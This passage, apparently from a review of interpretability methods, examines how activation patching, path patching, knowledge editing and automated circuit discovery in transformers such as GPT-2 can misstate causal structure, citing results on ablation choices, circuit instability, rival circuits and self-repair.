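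When an effect is overdetermined, with two parallel routes that can each produce it alone, the mistake depends on the patching direction. Noising one route at a time misses both. Denoising finds both, but each appears to account for the whole effect, so an analyst who stops at the first would present it as the mechanism.

Testing components in combination would catch these cases, but there are too many to test every combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups. Mueller suggests removing a component where it is active and also activating it where it is inactive, which would find either input to an OR gate.

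It is unclear how common overdetermination is. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Researchers have found a related case, in which a backup component takes over only after they ablate the main one.

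A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C, as in Mueller's example of the hiker and the boulder. Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that A affects C in such a chain. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must pass through B.

The small network with y = B − A breaks the second condition, because the skip connection runs from A to y without passing through B.

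A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C, even when only one path connects A to C. Suppose C = max(0, B − 1), and changing A from 0 to 1 raises B from 0 to 1. C stays at 0. Some other input can raise B to 2, which raises C to 1, so B does affect C, but only at values of B that A cannot produce. An analyst who tested A's effect on B with one intervention and B's effect on C with another would correctly find both effects but wrongly conclude that A affects C.

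Activation patching avoids this second failure for a single mediator because it gives B the value that the changed input produces. If the change in A raises B only to 1, patching correctly finds no indirect effect on C. Ablating B to zero, or setting it to an arbitrary high value, can wrongly indicate one.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues sought further support for their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second weight matrix as a lookup table in which the subject is the key and the facts about it are the value. For example, ROME can change the matrix so that the key for the Space Needle retrieves a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". They edited layer 18, at the centre of the MLP effects they had traced. The edits worked well, and many took this as evidence that the facts were stored in that layer.

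In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effects of the MLP layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger effects.

Tracing effects were poor predictors of editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

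ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

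Hase and colleagues argued that where a model carries information and where an edit works best are different questions, and they did not conclude that tracing is wrong. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing also correctly identified the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. Mueller suggests that redundant causes and broken chains may explain part of the mismatch between tracing and editing results.

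In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) made a stronger case against using successful edits to infer where a behaviour is located. They took a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and selected the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did much less. But when they optimised the edits, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 random heads individually, and for five of them an optimised edit worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model. They selected the original heads by correlation rather than tracing, but their objection applies to any claim about location that rests on a successful edit.

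Later work gives more support to tracing as a rough guide. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including some that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. All four models in their main comparison had the early site that Meng and colleagues described, in the MLPs at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing overlapped with this site but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring the edits directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) starts from tracing on Gemma-2-2B and also compares eight bands of layers on 1,000 facts.

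In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and words with larger average tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller advantage on Gemma3, where edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% of the time at the last three layers.

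These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for a particular fact. Averages over many facts can point to a useful region even when the trace of one fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. Individual traces can also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. They tried only a few prompts, so this shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

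### Joining single effects into a sequence

A successful edit at layer 6 does not establish that the model looks up the fact there, let alone what happens next. Single patching effects are each exact, but they do not establish a sequence either. The two networks below both have an input X, an earlier component M₁ and a later component M₂. In both, X rises from 0 to 1.

| Network | Total effect | Effect through M₁ | Effect through M₂ | Effect through M₁ with M₂ held fixed |
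|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ = X, M₂ = X, y = M₁ + M₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₁ = X, M₂ = M₁, y = M₂ + X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, M₁ and M₂ work in parallel. In the second, M₁ acts only through M₂. Both networks have the same total effects and the same single effects, and noising and denoising give effects of the same size because both networks are linear. If an analyst ordered the components by layer and drew an arrow from M₁ to M₂, the arrow would be correct for the second network but would add a step that the first doesn't have.

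The two networks differ in the last column. Path patching uses the same idea. It changes a component's value for one chosen receiver and keeps the original value for all the others. If only M₂ receives the new value of M₁, y changes in the second network but not in the first.

Pearl had already defined such path-specific effects. Suppose X directly affects Z and W, Z directly affects W and Y, and W directly affects Y. To isolate the effect along the path X → Z → W → Y, researchers must give W the value Z takes after X changes, while giving Y the value Z had before. A patient cannot have two values of Z at once, and Pearl showed that ordinary data cannot identify this effect in general, even if the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes. In a neural network, researchers can pass different values of Z to W and Y.

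Meng and colleagues tested part of their proposed mechanism this way. They restored a state at the subject's last token but froze the MLPs at that token in their noisy condition. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention at the same token made no comparable difference. This is good evidence that the early states act through the MLPs in the middle layers, which the single effects alone could not show.

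*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied the same test to GPT-J. Attention in the earliest layers had a strong single effect at the subject's last token, but freezing attention there suggested that it was not an important mediator of factual recall.

The architecture partly guarantees the next step in the mechanism, from the MLPs to later attention. In a transformer, information can move from the subject to the end of the prompt only through attention, so some attention step has to follow the MLPs if their output is to reach the answer. The claim that attention in the late layers does the copying rests on separate single effects, since the frozen runs tested attention only at the subject.

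Path patching can thus determine whether one component acts through another, but the effect it measures still depends on the direction of the patch. With two routes into an OR gate, switching one on while the other is off changes the output by 1, but switching it off while the other is on changes nothing. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) therefore distinguishes "pure" from "total" path-specific effects. The pure effect of one set of paths and the total effect of the rest add up to the overall effect, but the analyst still has to choose which set to measure in which way.

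A path can also carry a real effect that does not appear in the net result. In the network with y = B − A, path patching correctly gives the route through B an effect of +1 when A rises from 2 to 3, but y does not change. Mueller also warns that a chain built by joining two separately tested paths can fail for the same reasons as a chain of single components.

There are too many paths to test them all. A path can take 26 routes through each block of GPT-2 small, because it can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. Twelve blocks give 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths from input to output, even without counting the different token positions. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing which paths to test.

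## From component scores to a circuit

Circuit discovery tests single edges because there are far too many paths to test. GPT-2 small has only tens of thousands of edges. A typical method scores each edge by its effect on the output, keeps the edges that pass a cutoff, and returns the resulting subgraph as the circuit. The remaining edges form chains wherever they connect, but the method has not tested those chains as a whole.

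### Pruning backwards from the output

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts from the full graph and removes edges one at a time. The analyst supplies normal prompts that elicit a behaviour, altered prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. In the "greater-than" task, for example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The altered prompts use start years ending in 01, so almost any continuation is valid.

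ACDC visits the nodes from output to input. At each node v, it takes the parents w one by one and replaces what v receives from w with w's output on the altered prompt. This is noising applied to a single edge. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

D(G ‖ H without w → v) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is the subgraph that remains so far, and D is the KL divergence between their predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each removal changes H, so later tests take place in a partly ablated network. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, since a hundred removals could each add slightly less than τ.

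On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand.

The analyst chooses the order in which ACDC visits a node's parents, and that order can change the result. Suppose heads A and B both feed an OR gate. If ACDC tests A first, B keeps the gate on, so ACDC removes A. Removing B would then change the output, so ACDC keeps B. Testing B first leaves A in the circuit instead. When ACDC's developers built a small transformer with such a gate, ACDC recovered only one of the two heads. With an AND gate, it would keep both heads in either order.

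In the developers' experiments on trained models, the visiting order affected the results in one case, a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences. Visiting each layer's heads in increasing order of index gave better circuits. The indices are arbitrary labels that don't affect the network's computation, so this effect comes entirely from the procedure.

The architecture fixes the direction of every edge, so the visiting order cannot reverse one. But the order can determine which of several parallel routes stays in the circuit, which supports the criticism that a method picks one chain where many run in parallel.

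### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching, or EAP, which estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge carries the activation e on the normal prompt and e′ on the altered one, its score is

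|(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e|

where L is a measure of performance on the task and the gradient comes from the normal run. This is a first-order approximation. It assumes that L keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves from e to e′.

Like plain gradients for inputs, the approximation fails when the output has levelled off. The gradient is then close to zero, so the edge gets a score near zero even if patching it would change L a great deal. The method also fails completely if L is the KL divergence from the normal output, because that divergence is at its minimum in the normal run and so every gradient is zero.

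Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and judging by the line of best fit, EAP roughly doubled the true effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did. A method can apparently rank many of the important edges near the top while estimating their effects badly.

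Integrated gradients can repair the flat-gradient problem. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the model on a series of blends between the altered input x′ and the normal input x, and average the gradients. For an edge from u to v, their method, EAP-IG, gives the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂v

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the normal and altered prompts, the gradient is with respect to v's input, and k runs from 1 to m. The blends change every activation at once, so the score need not equal the effect of patching one edge, however many steps the analyst uses.

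Hanna and colleagues used only five steps, and averaging the gradients at only the two ends did about as well on five of their six tasks. The choice of path therefore seems to matter less here than for input scores, perhaps because the normal and altered prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

Their circuits were generally more faithful than EAP's, but they did not always match those from exact patching. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave some milk to someone, and it must complete the sentence with "Mary". Circuits from exact patching quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the researchers measured performance by the difference between the two names' scores.

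EAP-IG remains in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) prefers it to EAP for the same reason, that EAP misses important components when their gradients are near zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that scoring edges by KL divergence optimises the quantity researchers later use to judge the circuit. That should improve faithfulness scores, but it also makes a high score weaker as independent evidence for the circuit.

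### Learned masks and the final cutoff

Some methods choose all the components together. Subnetwork Probing, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adapted for circuits, gives each component a mask s between 0 and 1 and replaces its activation a with a mixture of a and its altered value a′:

s·a + (1 − s)·a′

Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimise

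D(G ‖ H) + λ × (number of components kept)

and the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at the end. The penalty λ sets the price of keeping a component. A learned mask has no visiting order, but it can still discard parallel causes. With the OR gate, keeping both heads costs an extra λ and improves nothing, so the objective favours keeping one without specifying which. In the toy transformer, Subnetwork Probing also found only one of the two inputs, along with several nodes that did not belong.

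Every method needs a cutoff, whether τ, λ or a number of edges. On IOI, ACDC with τ = 0.0575 returned a circuit with nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the circuit that researchers had built by hand. With τ = 0.00398, on a graph that separated queries, keys and values, it returned 443 edges. This larger circuit included "negative" heads, which push against the right answer, and several heads that were not in the hand-built circuit. The smaller circuit omits the negative heads, even though they influence the network's output on these prompts.

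EAP and EAP-IG rank edges, and the simplest way to build a circuit from them is to keep the top k. The resulting circuit often contains nodes with no inputs or no outputs, which the analyst then deletes. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy rule that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a node already in the circuit. Every node it adds has an output, but some may have no inputs, and they deleted those. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP left many heads without inputs under either rule, and nothing remained of its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits after the deletions.

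These rules guarantee that every remaining edge lies on some path from input to output. Even random scores would produce a diagram of complete chains, as long as any edges survived, so the diagram's connectedness is not evidence that the network computes in those chains.

To decide how many edges are enough, researchers usually measure faithfulness on a scale set by the full model:

faithfulness = (c − b′)/(b − b′)

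Here c is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on normal prompts, and b′ is the full model's performance on altered ones. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reached at least 85% with 1 to 2% of the edges. No particular target is privileged, so *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the circuit size needed for each of several targets.

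### Ablations as different questions

The value that replaces an ablated activation changes the question that the analyst is asking:

- Zero ablation measures what the network loses if the component outputs nothing.
- Mean ablation removes what varies between the prompts in a set and keeps what they share.
- Counterfactual ablation, also called resampling, uses the output on an altered prompt. It measures the effect of the particular difference between the two prompts.
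- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. It measures how much the network needs the component's output to vary, after the best available fixed substitute.

To see how much the answers can differ, suppose a component outputs a = 2 on one prompt and a = 4 on another. The table gives the average absolute error in y after each ablation, for two networks that use this output differently.

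| Replacement for a | Error if y = a | Error if y = (a − 3)² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 8 |
| Mean, which is 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value on the other prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

In the second network, y is 1 on both prompts. Swapping the two values of a has no effect, but replacing a with their average, 3, a value the component never takes, gives y = 0. An analyst using mean ablation would keep the component, while one using counterfactual or optimal ablation would drop it.

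Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes expected loss. Because this constant is the same for every prompt, it can carry information the prompts share but not information that distinguishes them. Optimal ablation therefore does not reveal whether the network needs the shared information.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that such differences affect published circuits. They listed six choices in an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to treat token positions separately. Seven earlier studies had all used different combinations. The original IOI study reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and with separate token positions the median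 exceeded 100%. Using counterfactual values instead of means as replacements lowered the score. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average hid many prompts where the circuit behaved unlike the model.

The choice of ablation can also decide whether an edge belongs in the circuit at all. Researchers compiled a tiny transformer from a program instead of training it. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head matters only because it carries the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so counterfactual ablation preserves the information and the circuit can omit the edge. Miller and colleagues found that three discovery methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was defined with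 the same ablation the methods used.

They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, while one who takes that decision as given should use mean ablation. The disagreement is therefore legitimate, but a circuit found with counterfactual ablation still omits a step that the network needs, and readers will miss the omission unless the researcher states which ablation they used.

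More recent results from Méloux and colleagues suggest that how much the choice of ablation matters depends on the task. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits found with mean and counterfactual ablation had an overlap of 0.57 on the greater-than task and 0.96 on subject–verb agreement. On each task, the two circuits were almost equally faithful. The comparison did not include zero or optimal ablation.

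### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, so its results should come with a measure of uncertainty. For exact patching scores in GPT-2 small, they computed each edge's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its score across prompts divided by the absolute value of its mean. This was often about 0.5. For EAP's approximate scores, it often exceeded 1, so the standard deviation was larger than the size of the average effect.

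An edge's exact score varies because the edge can matter more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. A single circuit for the whole task hides this variation. Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty about the mean score. With 100 independent prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a coefficient of 1 gives 10%. Errors of this size may still move many edges across a cutoff if their scores are close together.

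To see how the final circuits varied, the researchers bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 new datasets from them with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard overlap between the circuits was 0.56. It was 0.80 with paraphrased prompts and 0.79 with fresh prompts from the same kind of source.

The averages for bootstrapping and paraphrasing cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that have both results, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.80 for paraphrasing, a wider gap than between the overall averages. But the bootstrapped circuits were also much worse on some of these tasks. On IOI, the bootstrapped circuits for the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, compared with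 16 to 18% for the circuits from paraphrased prompts. Some of the instability may come from the method failing to find a working circuit.

The results also differed between models. The circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small was the same every time, while the circuits for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average overlap of 0.33.

Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers tried seven combinations of scoring method, ablation and averaging rule, and compared each circuit with the median circuit for the task. The lowest overlap was 0.09 on the greater-than task and 0.07 on IOI. These figures are less striking than they look because the circuits were small. The two IOI circuits have six and nine edges and share one. The two greater-than circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three, and circuits of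 those sizes can overlap by at most 0.36. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence about how much good circuits differ.

A larger experiment on GPT-2 small found more agreement between circuits. Across 330 greater-than circuits from different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. Seven of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half appeared in fewer than 10%. This suggests that the circuits share a small, stable core of edges while the rest vary. The Jaccard index obscures this because it gives every edge equal weight.

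The researchers also varied the altered input by adding random noise to the token vectors at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and found circuits in GPT-2 small at each one. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. The parts of a network that respond to a slight disturbance need not be those that respond to a severe one, so a circuit that persists across amplitudes would support a broader claim than one that appears at a single amplitude.

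Non-identifiability means that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability is consistent with this but does not prove it, because limited data and approximation errors could also make circuits vary, and better methods could reduce both. Finding different circuits that are all faithful under fixed conditions would be stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues try to do this by searching for circuits with little overlap.

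### Comparing circuits between networks

Researchers also compare circuits to see whether two networks solve a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how the method of comparison affects the answer. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They mainly compared an ordinary dense model with a sparse one in which training held 75% of the weights at zero.

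Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from each model. A compact "core circuit" preserved the model's predictions when they ablated everything else. An "extended support graph" added the parts that read, route and write information around those predictions. A "fixed-loss pruning graph" contained the smallest set of top-ranked components that kept the loss within a chosen limit. The three kinds have different nodes and selection rules, so Sheng and Fu did not compare one kind with another.

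The researchers ranked each model's attention heads by the number of selected connections running through them and compared the top ten. The average overlap was 0.67 on problems that both models solved, which would suggest a largely shared mechanism, but most of the overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the software ordered tied heads by number, so even two unrelated networks would tend to have the same low-numbered heads in their top ten. When the researchers broke ties at random, using the same graphs and scores, the overlap fell to 0.03.

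Comparing connections instead of heads also gave a different result. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they joined, and by their role in simple and combined proofs. The overlap between the top ten groups was 0.16, almost the same as the 0.155 from random sampling that took the scores into account. The overlap exceeded the random average at other sparsity levels, so this result does not rule out shared structure between dense and sparse models in general.

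Node definitions had less effect on graph size. Sheng and Fu built the two larger kinds of graph twice, once with a single node for a head's queries and keys and once with separate nodes. They then compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different checkpoints, ranking them by the fraction of available nodes in their graphs. The rankings agreed under both definitions, and the average fractions for models that had started from the full training curriculum differed by at most 0.024. The ranking also held when they extracted the core circuit again.

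For the pruning graph, the two node definitions gave the same ranking at every loss budget from 0.04 to 0.20, but that ranking changed between 0.04 and 0.08. A claim that one model has a larger circuit than another can thus hold under both node definitions and still depend on the loss budget. Sheng and Fu also note that a stable ranking of sizes does not show that the graphs contain the same components.

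The researchers also ran an intervention on the sparse model, and its result does not depend on overlap. They ablated the components that were in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the simpler proofs they were built from. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99%. This is evidence that those components are specialised, but not evidence of when they act relative to the others.

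### Connected edges and actual routes

The Jaccard index compares sets, so the overlap results from Méloux and colleagues and from Sheng and Fu measure how much circuits overlap in their components, not the order of their steps. Two circuits could carry out the same sequence with no heads in common, or have the same heads but connect them differently.

Edge scores contain more information about order, because patching an edge tests whether the input one component receives from another affects the output. But the test measures the combined effect through every route from the receiving component to the output. Suppose B receives values from A and D and outputs them as a pair. C copies D's value from that pair, and the output y is the sum of C and A's value, which y takes directly from B. Ablating any of the five edges (A → B, D → B, B → C, B → y and C → y) changes y, so a discovery method would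 correctly keep them all. The diagram then contains the chain A → B → C → y, although A has no effect on C.

The circuit in this example is the whole network, so it is perfectly faithful, and faithfulness tests cannot detect the false chain. Miller and colleagues describe a stricter approach that treats every path from input to output as a separate branch and ablates branches individually. This would show that the branch from A through C carries nothing, but there are usually too many branches to test. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments.

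Sheng and Fu report one example in which the dense and sparse models follow the same broad sequence, though with different individual components. In both, attention selects information from earlier in the proof and writes it to the residual stream, and later MLPs promote the correct next step. This supports a common order at a coarse level, but part of that order is unavoidable because an attention head has to read information before it can write it.

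The greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small offer a more specific candidate. The edge from the layer-9 MLP to the layer-10 MLP appeared in 89% of the 330 circuits, and the edge from the layer-10 MLP to the output appeared in 92%. At least 80% of the circuits therefore contain both edges, which form a two-step chain to the output. The chain is stable across many choices of method, but path patching is still needed to confirm that the layer-10 MLP passes on what it receives from layer 9.

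## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

An explanation is identifiable if the method's own criteria single it out. Unstable circuits alone are not enough to show whether an explanation is identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* avoids this problem by studying networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be checked.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

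The researchers trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two directions.

In one direction, they tried every subgraph of the trained network, kept those that reproduced its behaviour without error, and looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates. One tiny XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 gate interpretations each, or some 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

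An analyst can read the same neuron as different logic gates because its activation can take more than two values, while a gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 perfect mappings, counting only minimal ones. The choice of algorithm matters for causal order. For example, a network could compute XOR as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). These algorithms have the same inputs and output but different intermediate steps.

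Larger networks had many more valid explanations. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer, perhaps because neurons that contribute to several outputs are more constrained.

These counts do not carry over directly to language models. XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail, whereas researchers can test a language model's circuit on hundreds of varied prompts. But a language model also has far more candidate circuits. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs, too many to enumerate.

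### Searching for rivals in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues instead searched for rival circuits deliberately. Their method gives every edge e an adjustable score lₑ, which the function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the method is to keep the edge. Training rewards a subgraph for getting the right answers, for being small, and for being complete, which means that the rest of the network fails without it. Once a search has found a subgraph R, the next search adds a penalty:

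λ × (1/|E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here E is the set of all edges and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reusing an edge from R now increases the penalty, so the search selects other edges if they work equally well.

Chen and colleagues call their subgraphs sheaves. A sheaf has to perform the task alone under zero ablation, which is harder than under the mean or counterfactual ablation used to test most circuits.

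On IOI, where the model must answer "Mary" instead of "John", two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11% and had accuracies above 91%.

The researchers then ran the IOI search 20 times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but it is also evidence for one. Twenty random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and with only the 11 shared edges, the model still chose the right name on over 90% of prompts.

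Other methods gave less varied results. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

### Many parts of one sum

Chen and colleagues explain these competing circuits by how a transformer adds up contributions in the residual stream. Suppose ten edges each add one point to Mary's lead over John. Any five give the right answer on their own, and so do the other five. A search could therefore return two circuits that each give the right answer but share no edges, although all ten edges contribute in the intact model.

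Their theorem generalises this idea. The number of possible subgraphs grows so fast with network size that many must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's top answer leads by at least γ, and a subgraph changes every answer's score by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same. Chen and colleagues attribute the near-matches to superposition, since many contributions share the same space.

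The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that edge effects are locally linear, but the sheaves replace more than 96% of the edges with zeros, which is a large change. The theorem makes rival circuits plausible, but it may not describe the ones the search found.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides better evidence that contributions add up. Yavuz tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions, whereas changing random neurons never had this effect.

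Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the other 13. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the subsets' effects fairly well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90).

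We would expect this pattern from the ten-edge example, since overturning a small lead takes fewer neurons. However, Yavuz chose the 4-point cutoff after seeing some of the results. Activations from an unrelated question also cut the lead substantially, so part of the effect is general disruption rather than a specific push towards "Simba".

Removing any one of the ten edges leaves the answer unchanged but lowers its lead by a point. The overdetermination that Mueller warned about would therefore hide the edges only from an analyst who checks the answer but not the lead.

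### What a circuit that works alone shows

When Chen and colleagues removed the first IOI sheaf, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as a coin toss. Removing the second gave 45.8%. If the two sheaves were separate mechanisms that both operate in the intact model, it should still answer correctly after losing either one, because they share only 96 edges and the other would be left nearly whole.

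Either the shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or a sheaf that works alone stops working when other parts of the network run beside it. In both cases, the sheaves are not two complete, independent mechanisms. The search's completeness term also encouraged this result, because it rewards sheaves whose removal breaks the task.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest sheaf they could find. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Alone, it chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts. A diagram of it would be a simple chain, and cutting any link of a chain should do as much damage as cutting all of them. The full model behaves differently:

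| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two of the three makes the model rank the wrong name above the correct one on most prompts, so the edges matter together. They do not act as a single chain in the intact model, even though they form one in isolation.

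The sheaf may even solve the task in a way the full model doesn't. Its head receives nothing through its queries and keys, so it spreads its attention evenly over the text. The paper that introduced IOI identified this head as one of the negative heads, which lower the scores of names they attend to. John appears twice in the prompt and Mary once, so lowering each name's score at every mention would favour Mary. If this is how the sheaf works, it gets the right answer from a head that normally lowers that answer's score.

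Setting activations to zero can mislead in larger circuits too. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so setting them to zero removed a near-constant signal that the model relies on. There was no sign that this signal carried information about any particular city.

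### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers knew before these experiments that a network can keep working after losing an important part. In 2022, Wang and colleagues, who introduced IOI, found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which do little in a normal run but take over when researchers ablate the heads that usually copy the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the hydra effect, also called self-repair, in which another component compensates after the ablation of an important head or layer.

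Later work found redundancy without damaging the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues. As the model reasoned step by step, several pathways wrote the answer in parallel, each drawing on a different part of the text.

Self-repair makes it harder to infer causal order from ablation. Suppose head B supplies the answer only when head A fails to. Ablating A then has little effect on the output, and a diagram of the ablated run shows B supplying the answer. An analyst could wrongly conclude that A is unimportant and that B is a normal step in the computation.

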